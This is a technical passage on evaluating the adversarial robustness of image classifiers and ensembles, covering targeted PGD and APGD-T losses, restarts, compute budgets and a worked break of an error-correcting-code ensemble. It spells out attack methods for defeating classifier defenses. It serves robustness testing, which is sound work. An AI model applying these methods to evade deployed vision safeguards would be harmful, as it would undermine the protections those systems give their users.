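Both targeted attacks run once, for 100 steps, against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original picture. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so APGD-T tries them all and amounts to MultiTargeted with one run per class and a different loss. On ImageNet it leaves 990 wrong classes untried.

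APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region, and checks its progress at fixed points. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the highest loss found has changed since the previous check. After each halving, it continues from the best point found.

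APGD-T maximizes a scaled version of the logit difference, the targeted difference-of-logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. The cat picture had logits of 5.0 for cat, 3.2 for dog and 1.1 for frog. Suppose the next one is 0.5. The denominator is then 5.0 − 0.8 = 4.2, and the loss is −1.8/4.2 = −0.43 for the target "dog" and −3.9/4.2 = −0.93 for "frog".

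Multiplying every logit by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged, so a defense can't weaken the attack just by producing very large logits. The untargeted version of the loss divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. With "frog" as the target, the numerator and denominator would both be 3.9. Both would change together, so the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero. Using the average of two logits in the denominator prevents this. Because the formula uses the fourth-highest logit, it needs at least four classes.

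The ratio cancels a scale shared by all of an ensemble's merged scores, but not differences in scale between members, so a member with large logits still dominates an average. The denominator also changes with the picture, so the loss isn't linear even for a linear model. The theorem about MultiTargeted therefore doesn't directly apply to APGD-T.

FAB-T looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake instead of the highest loss within ε. Croce and Hein (2019) describe the method in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. At each step, it uses the current logits and gradients to compute a flat approximation of the boundary between the true class and the target. It then moves to a point on that flat boundary that is a compromise between the point nearest the current picture and the point nearest the original. When it finds a misclassified picture,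 it moves a tenth of the way back toward the original and searches from there for a closer one. As in MultiTargeted, any wrong prediction counts as a success.

The original FAB attack is untargeted. At each step it estimates the distance to every class boundary and moves toward the nearest, which keeps it from pursuing a high-scoring class whose boundary is too far away to reach. This requires the gradients of all the logits, so time and memory grow with the number of classes. With a fixed target, the attack needs only the gradient of one logit difference.

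FAB-T may add little once APGD-T has run. Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, removed parts of AutoAttack one at a time and tested the rest on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three robust networks, adding FAB-T raised the success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points and more than doubled the number of network passes.

### Choosing targets among 100 or 1,000 classes

At 100 steps per run, attacking all 99 wrong classes of CIFAR-100 takes 19,800 network passes for each picture that withstands the attack, and attacking all 999 of ImageNet takes nearly 200,000. Evaluators therefore target only a few classes, usually the highest-scoring wrong ones.

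A wrong class with a lower score can be easier to reach than one with a higher score. By the formula for linear models above, a target is reachable if its gap to the true class is smaller than ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Dividing the gap by that sum gives the smallest ε at which the target becomes reachable. On the cat picture, the gap is 1.8 for dog and 3.9 for frog. Suppose the slopes add up to 50 for dog and 140 for frog. Dog then needs a change of 1.8/50 = 0.036 per pixel, and frog needs 3.9/140 = 0.028. At ε = 0.031 only frog is reachable, but a list of one target chosen by score would contain dog.

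MALT, an attack by Melamed and colleagues, applies this idea. It takes the 100 highest-scoring classes, computes the gradient for each, and divides the gap between that class's score and the predicted class's score by the size of the difference between their gradients. It then runs APGD on the nine classes with the smallest ratios. MALT computes this ratio only once, at the original image, while FAB uses it at every step. The ranking adds 100 backward passes to the attack's 1,800 passes.

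In tests, MALT succeeded on every picture where AutoAttack succeeded, plus a few more. On two ImageNet pictures where AutoAttack failed, the classes that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by score, outside the top nine. Robust accuracy was only 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points lower under MALT than under AutoAttack on five ImageNet networks, a difference of one to three of the 5,000 test pictures, and at most 0.07 points lower on four CIFAR-100 networks. Targeting the top nine classes by score therefore found nearly everything that MALT could find. Ranking all 1,000 classes instead of 100 made no difference on the one network where this was tried.

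Melamed and colleagues also report that MALT runs about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet. Nearly all of the speedup comes from leaving out FAB-T and Square Attack, since APGD-T alone takes slightly less time than MALT. Omitting those two attacks is reasonable for the adversarially trained networks in their experiments, but it would be risky for a defense that might mask its gradients, because MALT relies on gradients both to choose its targets and to attack them.

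None of these networks was an ensemble, and a new ensemble may rank its classes less helpfully. Ranking by averaged probabilities can also cause problems. If a member's wrong-class logits lie 200 below its top logit, 32-bit arithmetic rounds all their probabilities to zero, which erases their order. Ranking by averaged logits avoids this.

A sensible plan for 100 or 1,000 classes is to start with the nine or ten highest-scoring targets and record which of them produce the successes. If the last few still turn up new adversarial examples, the list is too short. Re-ranking by gap and gradient takes little compute and can bring in classes that the scores ranked too low. The evaluator can then attack every wrong class on a random sample of the surviving images, which gives a direct estimate of how many adversarial examples the short list missed. For CIFAR-100, running all 99 targets on 100 survivors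 takes about as much compute as running nine targets on 1,100.

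## Adding random restarts and dividing the compute

One PGD run per wrong class may not be enough when an ensemble's combined scores are nonlinear in the input. Evaluators therefore repeat the runs from new random starting points and must decide how many repeats are worth the compute.

### What a restart changes

Random restarts and switching target classes address different failures, because a restart changes only the starting point, while a new target class changes the loss. Two of the small examples above show this.

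In the linear example with three classes, a single run that targets class 2 succeeds, but a hundred restarts would not help a run that targets class 1, which is unreachable. The ensemble that averages the probabilities of three two-class members has no other class to target, so only a restart can take the attack from the lower peak to the higher one.

A restart can also make up for an unsuitable loss, but only by luck, when the new starting point leads a margin-loss attack toward a different class.

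### How many starts are enough

Say that an attack "breaks" an image when it finds an adversarial example for it, and let p be the probability that one run from a random start breaks a given image, with the loss and all settings fixed. If the starts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At least one succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

To reach 95%, an attack needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) starts, rounded up.

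| Chance per start (p) | Success within 2 starts | Success within 5 starts | Starts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 97% | 5 |
| 13.3% | 25% | 51% | 21 |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

The top two rows correspond to the easier and the harder linear example from Gowal and colleagues.

The value of p varies from image to image because it depends on how much of the allowed region leads PGD to a high enough peak. It is zero if no adversarial example exists. It can also be zero when one does exist, for instance if saturated sigmoids leave PGD with no gradient wherever it starts, or if the runs are too short to reach it. An evaluator who sees only failed starts can't tell these cases apart. Five failures in a row are also weak evidence that p is zero, since all five starts will fail one time in twenty on an image with p = 45%.

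On real images, p can be much closer to zero than in one dimension. A random start shifts some pixel values in ways that help the attack and others in ways that hurt it, so most of the effect cancels. If a logit difference is equally steep in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a random start typically changes it by about 1/96 of the most an attack could achieve.

In the earlier cat picture, with slopes that add up to 50 for dog and 140 for frog, only frog is reachable at ε = 0.031. An attack can raise frog's logit difference by up to 4.3, but a random start typically moves it by less than 0.05. Frog begins 2.1 behind dog, so dog is still ahead after practically every random start, and an attack on the margin begins by raising dog's logit difference. Unless those steps also happen to raise frog's, the attack fails almost every time, while a single run that targets frog succeeds.

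When p differs between images, the results of early restarts also overstate how much later ones will help. Suppose half of 200 images have p = 50% and the other half have p = 1%. The average is 25.5%, and if every image had that value, five starts would break about 154 of them. With the mixed values, five starts break about 102, and the next five add only about 8 because the first five have already broken nearly all the easy images. Gowal and colleagues suspect that images with a low p explain why extra restarts of ordinary PGD stopped helping on their CIFAR-10 networks.

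### The nested loop and its cost

A full multi-targeted attack combines both remedies by running several starts for each target:

1. Run a cheap single-objective attack on every image and set aside the images it breaks.
2. For each remaining image, choose a target class and a random starting point, and run PGD on that target's logit difference.
3. Check the ensemble's own prediction after every step. If it is wrong, save the perturbed image and stop working on it.
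4. Otherwise continue with the next target. After the last target, go through the list again from new starting points, until each target has had its share of starts.

An evaluator could also give each target all of its starts before moving on to the next. The maximum compute is the same, but the attack might use five starts on an unreachable class before it tries a reachable one.

Checking every step matters because an attack can find an adversarial example and then lose it. Suppose a run targets "frog", and at step 40 the score for "dog" rises above the score for "cat", the correct class. The loss doesn't depend on the score for "dog", so by step 100 "cat" may be highest again, with "frog" still below it. Code that checks only the last step would then count the run as a failure, even though the image at step 40 was misclassified.

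Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found this flaw in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries. They call the result a silent success. They also reran the original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network. Robust accuracy was 67% on 100 images, but for 23 of those images the attack had reached an adversarial example and discarded it. Keeping those examples would have reduced robust accuracy to 44% without any improvement to the attack itself.

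The evaluator also has to combine the runs image by image. If 40 of 100 images survive each of two runs but only 30 survive both, robust accuracy is 30%, whereas averaging the two runs would give 40%. SecML-Torch's *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for an attack library, shows how to combine runs image by image in code, although its example network has no defense and its robust accuracy falls to 0% after one run.

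With nine targets, five starts per target and 100 steps per run, an image on which every run fails takes 9 × 5 × 100 = 4,500 gradient steps. Evaluators have used this setting against Verma and Swami's ensemble. Running the full attack on 1,000 images would take 4.5 million steps. A first pass with one 100-step run per image takes 100,000. If it fails on 200 images, the full attack on those takes at most 900,000 more, for a total of about 1 million.

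The saving is smaller for robust classifiers. If the first pass leaves 600 images, the total is 2.8 million.

Melis and colleagues measured the effect of dropping images from AutoAttack once they are misclassified. Its first two attacks, APGD-CE and APGD-T, use up to 2,000 network passes per image. They averaged 1,440 passes on a robust network, where 32% of the images ended up misclassified, and 629 on a network with masked gradients, where 76% did.

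### A diverse ensemble attacked step by step

Evaluators seldom report how much random restarts alone improved an attack. Tramèr and colleagues did so for their attack on an ensemble trained so that its members' predictions for the incorrect classes would differ. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed this defense in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, reasoning that an adversarial example made for one member would then be less likely to fool the others.

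Making the members' mistakes differ on ordinary images would have cost accuracy, since good networks make few mistakes there. Pang and colleagues therefore let all members agree on the true class and spread only the remaining probability in different ways. They trained the members together to minimize

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} L_{CE}\big(f_m(x), y\big) \;-\; \alpha\, H\big(\bar f(x)\big) \;-\; \beta \log V^2$$

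The first term is the members' total cross-entropy, which rewards each member for predicting the true class. H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. V is the volume spanned by the members' vectors of wrong-class probabilities, each rescaled to length 1. V² is 1 if no two members give probability to the same wrong class, and 0 if two members spread probability over the wrong classes in the same proportions.

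The entropy term is necessary because, as Pang and colleagues proved, without it every member is fully confident in the true class at the optimum, leaving no probability to spread over the wrong classes. With their settings (α = 2, β = 0.5) and three members, their formulas imply an ideal solution in which each member, shown a picture of a cat, assigns about 59% to "cat" and 14% to each of three wrong classes. Each member has a different three, so together they cover all nine wrong classes. Real networks only approximate this solution.

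The diverse ensemble misclassified 6.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 6.8% for an ordinary ensemble of the same three small networks. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, the diverse ensemble's accuracy was 48.4% and the ordinary ensemble's was 23.4%.

Their PGD took only ten steps of ε/10, which move a pixel value by at most ε, but a value that starts at a random point may be up to 2ε away from the edge it needs to reach. Even if the gradient never changed sign, about half of the values would stop short. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start, was slightly stronger than PGD and left 46.6% accuracy, although the random start is supposed to help. The small number of steps may explain this, because in BIM every value begins exactly ε from either edge.

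Tramèr and colleagues also thought it unlikely that the ensemble could be more robust than an adversarially trained model, as it seemed to be at ε = 0.02. In the original tables, though, the diverse ensemble was ahead only under BIM, with 31.0% against 27.8%. Under PGD it was behind, with 30.4% against 32.8%.

Nothing in the training objective seemed likely to mask gradients, so they kept ordinary PGD and changed its settings one at a time, at ε = 0.01:

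| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, repeated three times per image | 7% |
| Boundary-following attack on the survivors | 5% |
| The same attack, repeated | 0% |

Going beyond 250 steps made no difference, so the drop in accuracy from 10% to 7% comes from the random restarts alone. A larger step size and more steps had already lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points, so the restarts contributed little to the total drop, but they broke about 30% of the images that had survived until then.

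These figures also show how much p varies across images. The first 250-step run broke about 89% of the images that the ensemble classified correctly. If p were 89% for every image, two more starts would have left almost none unbroken. But each extra start broke only about 11% to 16% of the survivors, depending on whether the three repeats include the first run. Tramèr and colleagues say that repeats can generally raise an attack's success rate by 10% or more, so the gain here was fairly modest.

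PGD starts close to the original image and moves outward. The boundary-following attack developed by Brendel, Bethge and others starts from a misclassified image far away and moves toward the original along the boundary between right and wrong predictions. Tramèr and colleagues obtained the starting images by running PGD for 20 steps with a much larger limit, ε = 0.15. Twenty steps along the boundary then lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack lowered it to zero. Every PGD run had failed on the last 7% of images, but all of them had adversarial examples within ε = 0.01.

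They didn't try a multi-targeted attack on this ensemble, so it is unclear whether targeting each wrong class separately would have broken those images with less compute. The question is interesting for this design because when members favor different wrong classes, their averaged scores give an untargeted attack no clear direction.

Pintor and colleagues later reduced the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 0% on 100 images with 100 steps of PGD, without repeating the attack or adding a second one. They state a limit of 8/255 for their CIFAR models, about three times as large as 0.01, and this larger limit probably explains the difference.

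### Better starting points

If uniform random starts barely change the logits, better starts could raise p and reduce the number of repeats. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, proposed choosing starts that differ in the network's output. For each restart, their method draws a random weight between −1 and +1 for every class, collects these in a vector w, and takes a few steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits z:

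$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_k + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\, w^\top z(x_k))\big)$$

Here η is the step size. PGD then starts from the resulting picture with its usual loss. One draw might push the cat picture toward "frog" and away from "cat", and the next toward "truck". Two steps were enough, and each takes about as much compute as a PGD step.

On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the logits of two starting points was 6.41 with this method and 0.38 with uniform random starts. Ordinary PGD run for the same number of steps reached only 0.43, so the random weights caused the difference.

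The harder linear example shows why this helps. Positive and negative weights are equally likely, so half of the draws push the input to the left and half to the right. If the two steps are long enough to reach the edge, half of all starts reach δ = −1, the edge in the direction of the reachable class. That raises p from 13.3% to 50%, so five starts are enough where 21 were needed before.

Tashiro and colleagues compared random and diverse starts, using 20 restarts and the same total number of steps for each. Robust accuracy was lower with diverse starts, falling from 46.06% to 44.45% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.5% to 42.3% on ImageNet, but only from 90.31% to 90.21% on MNIST. With more steps, their attack reduced accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network to 44.00%, about the same as the 44.03% that Gowal and colleagues had reached with MultiTargeted. It used 20 restarts of 150 steps, or 3,000 steps per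 image, while MultiTargeted used at least 180,000. Diverse starts may achieve some of what separate targets do, because they can lead the attack to classes other than the leading one. None of these networks was an ensemble. On an ensemble that averages probabilities, the method would need the members' logits, since saturated probabilities would again leave it without a gradient.

The benefit of randomness comes from repeating the attack, and a single random start does little. Melis and colleagues turned off AutoAttack's random starts, so each attack began at the original image. On three robust networks, this changed the final success rate by about 0.1 percentage points or less, in no consistent direction. They didn't vary the number of restarts.

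Recent work tries to get more out of a single start. Al-Najjar and Jelasity changed only the beginning of APGD. Their attack uses cross-entropy in the initial phase and then switches to the scaled logit difference, without a fixed target. A refined version spends its first few steps pushing each image away from its tenth-ranked class, which on CIFAR-10 is the lowest-scoring one. These are the results for one CIFAR-10 network with a single start:

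| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy throughout | 70.28% | 272 s |
| APGD with scaled logit difference throughout | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Cross-entropy first, then scaled logit difference | 67.67% | 276 s |
| Refined version | 67.44% | 275 s |
| One run per target class | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

Swapping the order of the two losses left 69.55% accuracy, so the choice of the first loss matters. The refined version comes within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in a seventh of the time, which makes it a good candidate for the fast first pass. The full loop can then be run only on the images where the first pass fails.

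*Beyond Random Starts* (2026) goes further and trains a separate network, SPARK, to produce the starting perturbation, which an existing attack then refines using its own loss. The network must be trained first, but it then produces a start in only a few forward passes, which take little compute compared with hundreds of gradient steps. However, the method targets models that process images and text together, and it steers one image's internal representation toward that of another. It remains unknown whether it would help against an ensemble of classifiers.

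### Spending a fixed budget

An attacker can divide a fixed number of gradient steps among longer runs, more restarts and more targets. Gowal and colleagues recommend tuning the loss, optimizer and step size with a single start, then adding as many restarts as the compute allows. Their results on a public MNIST network support this order. The network's leaderboard listed 89.62% accuracy under 50 restarts of 100 steps. Better settings lowered this to 89.03% with the same compute, while using 360 times the compute (1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps) lowered it by only another 0.8 points.

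The attack on the diverse ensemble supports the same conclusion. Before adding restarts, an evaluator should lengthen the runs until the result stops changing, because restarting a run that is too short mostly produces more runs that are too short.

Some evaluators shorten the attack to save compute. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut AutoAttack's runs from 100 steps to 40 and tested only a quarter of the CIFAR test images, acknowledging that the attack would miss some borderline images. Testing 2,500 random images instead of 10,000 makes the estimate noisier, with a standard error of about one point, but doesn't favor the defense. Shorter runs, however, can only raise measured robust accuracy. When compute is limited, testing fewer images thoroughly is therefore better than shortening the attack.

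*Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) proposes skipping the computation of some network layers at some steps, which may be a better way to shorten a run than stopping it early. Stopping early is the special case in which the attack skips every layer after a certain step, so the best schedule of skipped layers is at least as good. That schedule is harder to find, because there are many more possible schedules than stopping points.

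Fewer restarts may be enough if the aim is only to rank models. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compared one restart with five on 20 models, using 10-step PGD, and found nearly the same ranking (a rank correlation above 0.97, where 1 means identical). But a ranking can stay the same while every model's robustness is overstated, so this result doesn't justify skipping restarts when checking a defense's claimed robust accuracy.

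The most systematic study of how to divide a budget is by Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They began with a pool of attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation. Each attack could run once without a target, from up to five random starts, or against the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. A greedy algorithm then spent the budget bit by bit, always on whatever improved the results most per network pass. They chose the division on 17 robust models and tested it on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per image, it came out as follows:

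| How the attack measures the perturbation | Initial untargeted runs | Random restarts | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel value | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |
| Straight-line distance | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |

In the top row, which uses the same measure as ε here, restarts received almost all the compute beyond the initial runs. Separate targets had the advantage on nearly linear networks, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because Scionis and colleagues scored attacks over a range of perturbation sizes, while an ordinary evaluation measures only whether an attack succeeds within one fixed ε. Their pool also contained several attacks with different losses, which may already provide some of the variety that targets add. The later compute also made little difference to the scores. With 4,000 passes, the combination already scored at least 98.5% of what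 the full pool could achieve on each of the 13 test models, and tripling the number of passes added less than 0.6 points.

That division of compute comes from tests on single classifiers only, so it may not carry over to an ensemble. An evaluator can check by trying both options on about 100 images that have survived the attack so far. At 100 steps per run, 900 steps per image allow either nine more starts with the margin loss or one more start for each of nine target classes. The option that breaks more images should get the rest of the budget.

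## A worked case: the ensemble built on error-correcting codes

Tramèr and colleagues attacked Verma and Swami's ensemble with a better loss, separate target classes and random restarts, and lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 57.4% to below 5%. The ensemble is a good worked example because it picks a class by comparing strings of bits, so the codewords show which members an attack has to fool to reach each wrong class.

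### From bits to a class

Verma and Swami give each class a codeword of N bits, each +1 or −1. They take the codewords from a Hadamard matrix, a square table in which any two rows differ in exactly half of their positions, so any two classes in their 32-bit code differ in 16 bits. With ordinary "one-hot" labels, which have a single 1 at the correct class's position, any two classes differ in only two positions.

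The networks produce one raw output z_j for each bit. The tanh function, a sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to +1, squashes each output, and the ensemble measures how well the results agree with each codeword:

$$h_k = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{k,j}\tanh(z_j)$$

Here a_{k,j} is bit j of the codeword for class k. The ensemble predicts the class with the highest score. That class's codeword is also the closest to the ensemble's output in straight-line distance, because all codewords have the same length. The formula in Tramèr and colleagues' paper picks the farthest codeword, which must be a misprint. To turn the scores into probabilities, Verma and Swami replace negative scores with zero and divide each score by the total.

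Later papers disagree about how many networks produce the bits. In the original design, each network outputs a quarter of the bits and shares no parameters with the others, so the 32-bit version has four networks that output eight bits each. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) retrained that version with the designers' code and also used four networks. Tramèr and colleagues describe a separate classifier for every bit. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) describes one-bit classifiers in groups of four that share layers. For a 16-bit code, this matches the original design, because a network with four outputs is equivalent to four one-bit classifiers with shared layers. For a 32-bit code, it would mean eight groups instead of four networks.

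The number of networks affects how hard the ensemble is to fool. If every output is close to +1 or −1, an attack on the 32-bit version has to flip nine of the 16 differing bits before the target class overtakes the true one. This means changing the outputs of nine networks if each produces one bit, but possibly only two if each produces eight.

Verma and Swami tested several versions with PGD on CIFAR-10:

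| Design | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One network, one-hot labels, softmax | 86.4% | 7.0% |
| One network, 16-bit code | 86.6% | 9.9% |
| Separate networks, one-hot labels | 87.7% | 10.0% |
| Separate networks, 16-bit code | 88.8% | 51.5% |
| Separate networks, 32-bit code | 89.1% | 57.4% |
| Separate networks, 64-bit code | 89.6% | 60.1% |
| Adversarially trained network | 87.1% | 47.0% |

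Neither the error-correcting code nor the separate networks helped much alone, but together they appeared to beat adversarial training, with a small fraction of the parameters and no loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

### Each target attacks different members

An attack that targets class t tries to raise its score above that of the true class y. Subtracting the two scores gives

$$h_t - h_y = \sum_{j=1}^{N}(a_{t,j}-a_{y,j})\tanh(z_j) = 2\sum_{j\in D} a_{t,j}\tanh(z_j)$$

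where D is the set of bits on which the two codewords differ. Wherever the codewords agree, the terms cancel. The attack therefore gets a gradient only from members that predict a bit in D, and a different target gives a different set.

Philippon and Gagné give an example of a code with five classes and ten members, each predicting one bit:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
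| Class 1 | − | − | − | + | + | − | − | − | − | + |
| Class 2 | + | − | − | − | − | − | + | − | + | − |
| Class 3 | + | − | + | + | + | − | + | + | + | − |
| Class 4 | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| Class 5 | − | + | − | + | − | − | + | + | + | − |

Suppose the picture belongs to class 1 and all ten members are right, with outputs very close to +1 or −1. Class 1 then has a score of 10. A wrong class trails by 2 points for each bit where its codeword differs from class 1's, and each time the attack flips a member's output at one of those bits, the gap shrinks by 4 points.

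| Target | Members that matter | Starting score | Gap to class 1 | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 9, 10 | −2 | −12 | 4 |
| Class 3 | 1, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10 | −2 | −12 | 4 |
| Class 4 | 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0 | −10 | 3 |
| Class 5 | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | −2 | −12 | 4 |

Only member 10 matters for every target. Member 2 matters only for class 5, and member 6 only for class 4.

Suppose that a perturbation within ε can flip members 1, 7, 9 and 10 together, but none of the others. An attack on the margin first targets class 4, the highest-scoring wrong class. Of the five members it tries to flip, only member 10 flips, which raises class 4's score to 2 and lowers class 1's to 8. The other wrong classes rise only to 0, so class 4 remains the target and the attack gets stuck trying to flip members 3, 4, 6 and 8. New random starts would rarely help, because they barely change the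 scores.

A run that targets class 2 flips members 1, 7, 9 and 10. The score for class 1 falls to 2 and the scores for classes 2 and 3 both rise to 6, so the ensemble misclassifies the input. Class 4 needed the fewest flips, but in a different set of members.

The example depends on an invented pattern of weak and strong members. In a Hadamard code, all the wrong classes also tie when every bit is right. In the 32-bit version, each scores 0 and the true class scores 32. Small errors in the outputs then determine which wrong class scores highest, and these errors may be a poor guide to which members the attack can flip.

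### The warning sign and the broken gradient

Tramèr and colleagues first noticed that the ensemble appeared to keep nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. At that ε, an attacker can set every pixel to 0.5, which turns every image into the same gray square. The ensemble must then give every image the same label, which will be correct for about one in ten, so a working attack should leave at most about 10% accuracy.

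The 40% figure probably comes from Verma and Swami's graph for MNIST, since the scale on their CIFAR-10 graph runs only to about 0.3. They used 200 images for each curve, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance can't explain the gap between 40% and 10%. They had made the gray-square argument themselves, but they took the graph as evidence against gradient masking because accuracy fell toward zero as ε grew further.

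Tramèr and colleagues found the likely cause in the code. After computing the class probabilities, the program took their logarithms and passed these to a softmax, and the cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. The first logarithm and the softmax cancel out mathematically, because the softmax exponentiates its inputs and the probabilities already add up to 1, but the sequence is very unstable in 32-bit arithmetic. The tanh functions add to the problem because their slope rounds to zero once a raw output reaches about 10.

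Replacing negative scores with zero can also flatten the loss, although Tramèr and colleagues don't mention this. In the ten-bit example, the scores start at 10, −2, −2, 0 and −2. The replacement leaves 10 and four zeros, so class 1 gets a probability of exactly 1. If an attack lowers class 1's score to 9, its probability is still 9/9, or 1. The loss stays flat until some wrong class has a positive score. Zero probabilities also have no finite logarithm, which is a problem for a program that takes the logarithm of every probability.

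These operations may not be the whole explanation. Verma and Swami's single network with a 16-bit code computed its probabilities with the same formula, but ordinary PGD reduced its accuracy to 9.9%. Perhaps the separate networks produced larger outputs, which would saturate more often.

### From 57% to below 5%

Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the logarithm from the model they attacked and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss, which they call the hinge loss. Without the squashing, the score difference for a target becomes

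$$2\sum_{j\in D} a_{t,j}\,z_j$$

Every differing bit now has the same slope, however confident its member is. This loss is easy to optimize, but it isn't consistent with the real decision. For example, three differing bits might have raw outputs of −10, +1 and +1, where positive values favor the target. The raw sum is −8, so the attack appears far from success. After squashing, the values are about −1, +0.76 and +0.76, and the target is already ahead. An evaluator should therefore use the simplified model to compute gradients and the original ensemble to check for success.

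With these changes, PGD reduced accuracy to below 20% at ε = 0.031. They then made three further changes:

1. They ran a separate attack for each of the nine wrong classes.
2. They repeated each run from five random starting points.
3. They counted an attack as successful if any of its 100 steps produced a misclassified picture, even if the last one didn't.

Accuracy fell below 5%. They describe these changes as tricks that typically gain a few percentage points, and report only the combined result, so their figures don't show how much of the drop came from targeting each class separately.

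The repaired gradient and the new loss removed more than 37 points, at least 65% of the total drop. The other three changes, including multi-targeting, together removed fewer than 20 points. So multi-targeting accounted for less than half of the drop in its best-known use against an ensemble.

Tramèr and colleagues left readers to work out whether a different loss could bring accuracy below 5% with a single untargeted run from one starting point.

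### Separating the changes

Philippon and Gagné trained their own coded ensembles and attacked each one with several versions of PGD. They used 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, ε = 0.031 and 200 steps per run. Every attack was untargeted, and they list no restarts. Their decoder applies the formula for h_k above and then an ordinary softmax, without the extra logarithm.

In three of the ensembles below, groups of four members share their first nine layers. In the fourth, every member is a completely separate network. "Last step" counts a success only if the run's final picture succeeds, while "any step" counts a success at any point in the run.

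| Ensemble | Cross-entropy, last step | Cross-entropy, any step | Margin loss, last step | Margin loss, any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, shared layers | 8.4% | 1.4% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| 32 bits, shared layers | 25.5% | 18.0% | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| 64 bits, shared layers | 34.1% | 31.3% | 12.0% | 5.6% |
| 16 bits, separate members | 41.1% | 26.4% | 41.8% | 26.6% |

The second row resembles the 2020 result. With the margin loss, the 32-bit ensemble kept 14.0% accuracy when only success at the attack's last step counted, and 3.3% when success at any step counted. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy from below 20% to below 5%, but they also added nine targets and five starts. Counting success at any step may therefore account for most of their final drop.

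The comparison isn't exact, because Philippon and Gagné trained different networks and ran PGD for twice as many steps. They also used a large step size of ε/3, about 0.01, which makes it easy for an attack to step into a misclassified region and out again, so counting every step would help the attack more than it does with small steps. Still, their result shows that one untargeted run can bring an ensemble of this general kind below 5%, which partly answers the question Tramèr and colleagues left open.

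The table also shows why the loss matters more for longer codes. From the shortest code to the longest, any two codewords differ in at least 8, 16 or 32 bits. If all the outputs are right and saturated, the nearest possible wrong class trails the true class by 16, 32 or 64 points. A softmax then gives that wrong class a probability of about 10⁻⁷, 10⁻¹⁴ or 10⁻²⁸, so cross-entropy has almost no slope for the longer codes. The measured accuracies fit this explanation. Cross-entropy did about as well as the margin loss on the 16-bit ensemble, but on the 64-bit one it left accuracy at 31.3%, compared with 5.6% for the margin loss.

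Removing tanh makes the scores even larger, so it should make cross-entropy a worse loss for the attack. For the 32-bit ensemble with shared layers, removing tanh raised the any-step accuracy from 18.0% to 40.0% under cross-entropy but made little difference under the margin loss (3.3% and 3.6%). An evaluator who removes the sigmoids from a coded ensemble should therefore change the loss too.

### Attacks on the codeword itself

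In the same year as Tramèr and colleagues, another group attacked this kind of ensemble in a different way. Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, pushed the raw outputs toward the codeword of a chosen class. Their attack looks for a perturbation δ that minimizes

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 - \lambda\,\min_i\big(2\,t_i\,z_i(x+\delta),\; c\big)$$

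where t_i is bit i of the target's codeword, c sets how confident the wrong answer should be, and λ balances success against the size of the change. The minimum picks out the bit that agrees least with the target. The attack therefore works on one bit at a time until every bit agrees by the required amount.

Two codewords in a 16-bit Hadamard code differ in eight bits. The attack flips all eight and has to keep the other eight unchanged, which is more than the decoder requires. When the outputs are saturated, flipping five of the differing bits is enough to put the target ahead of the true class.

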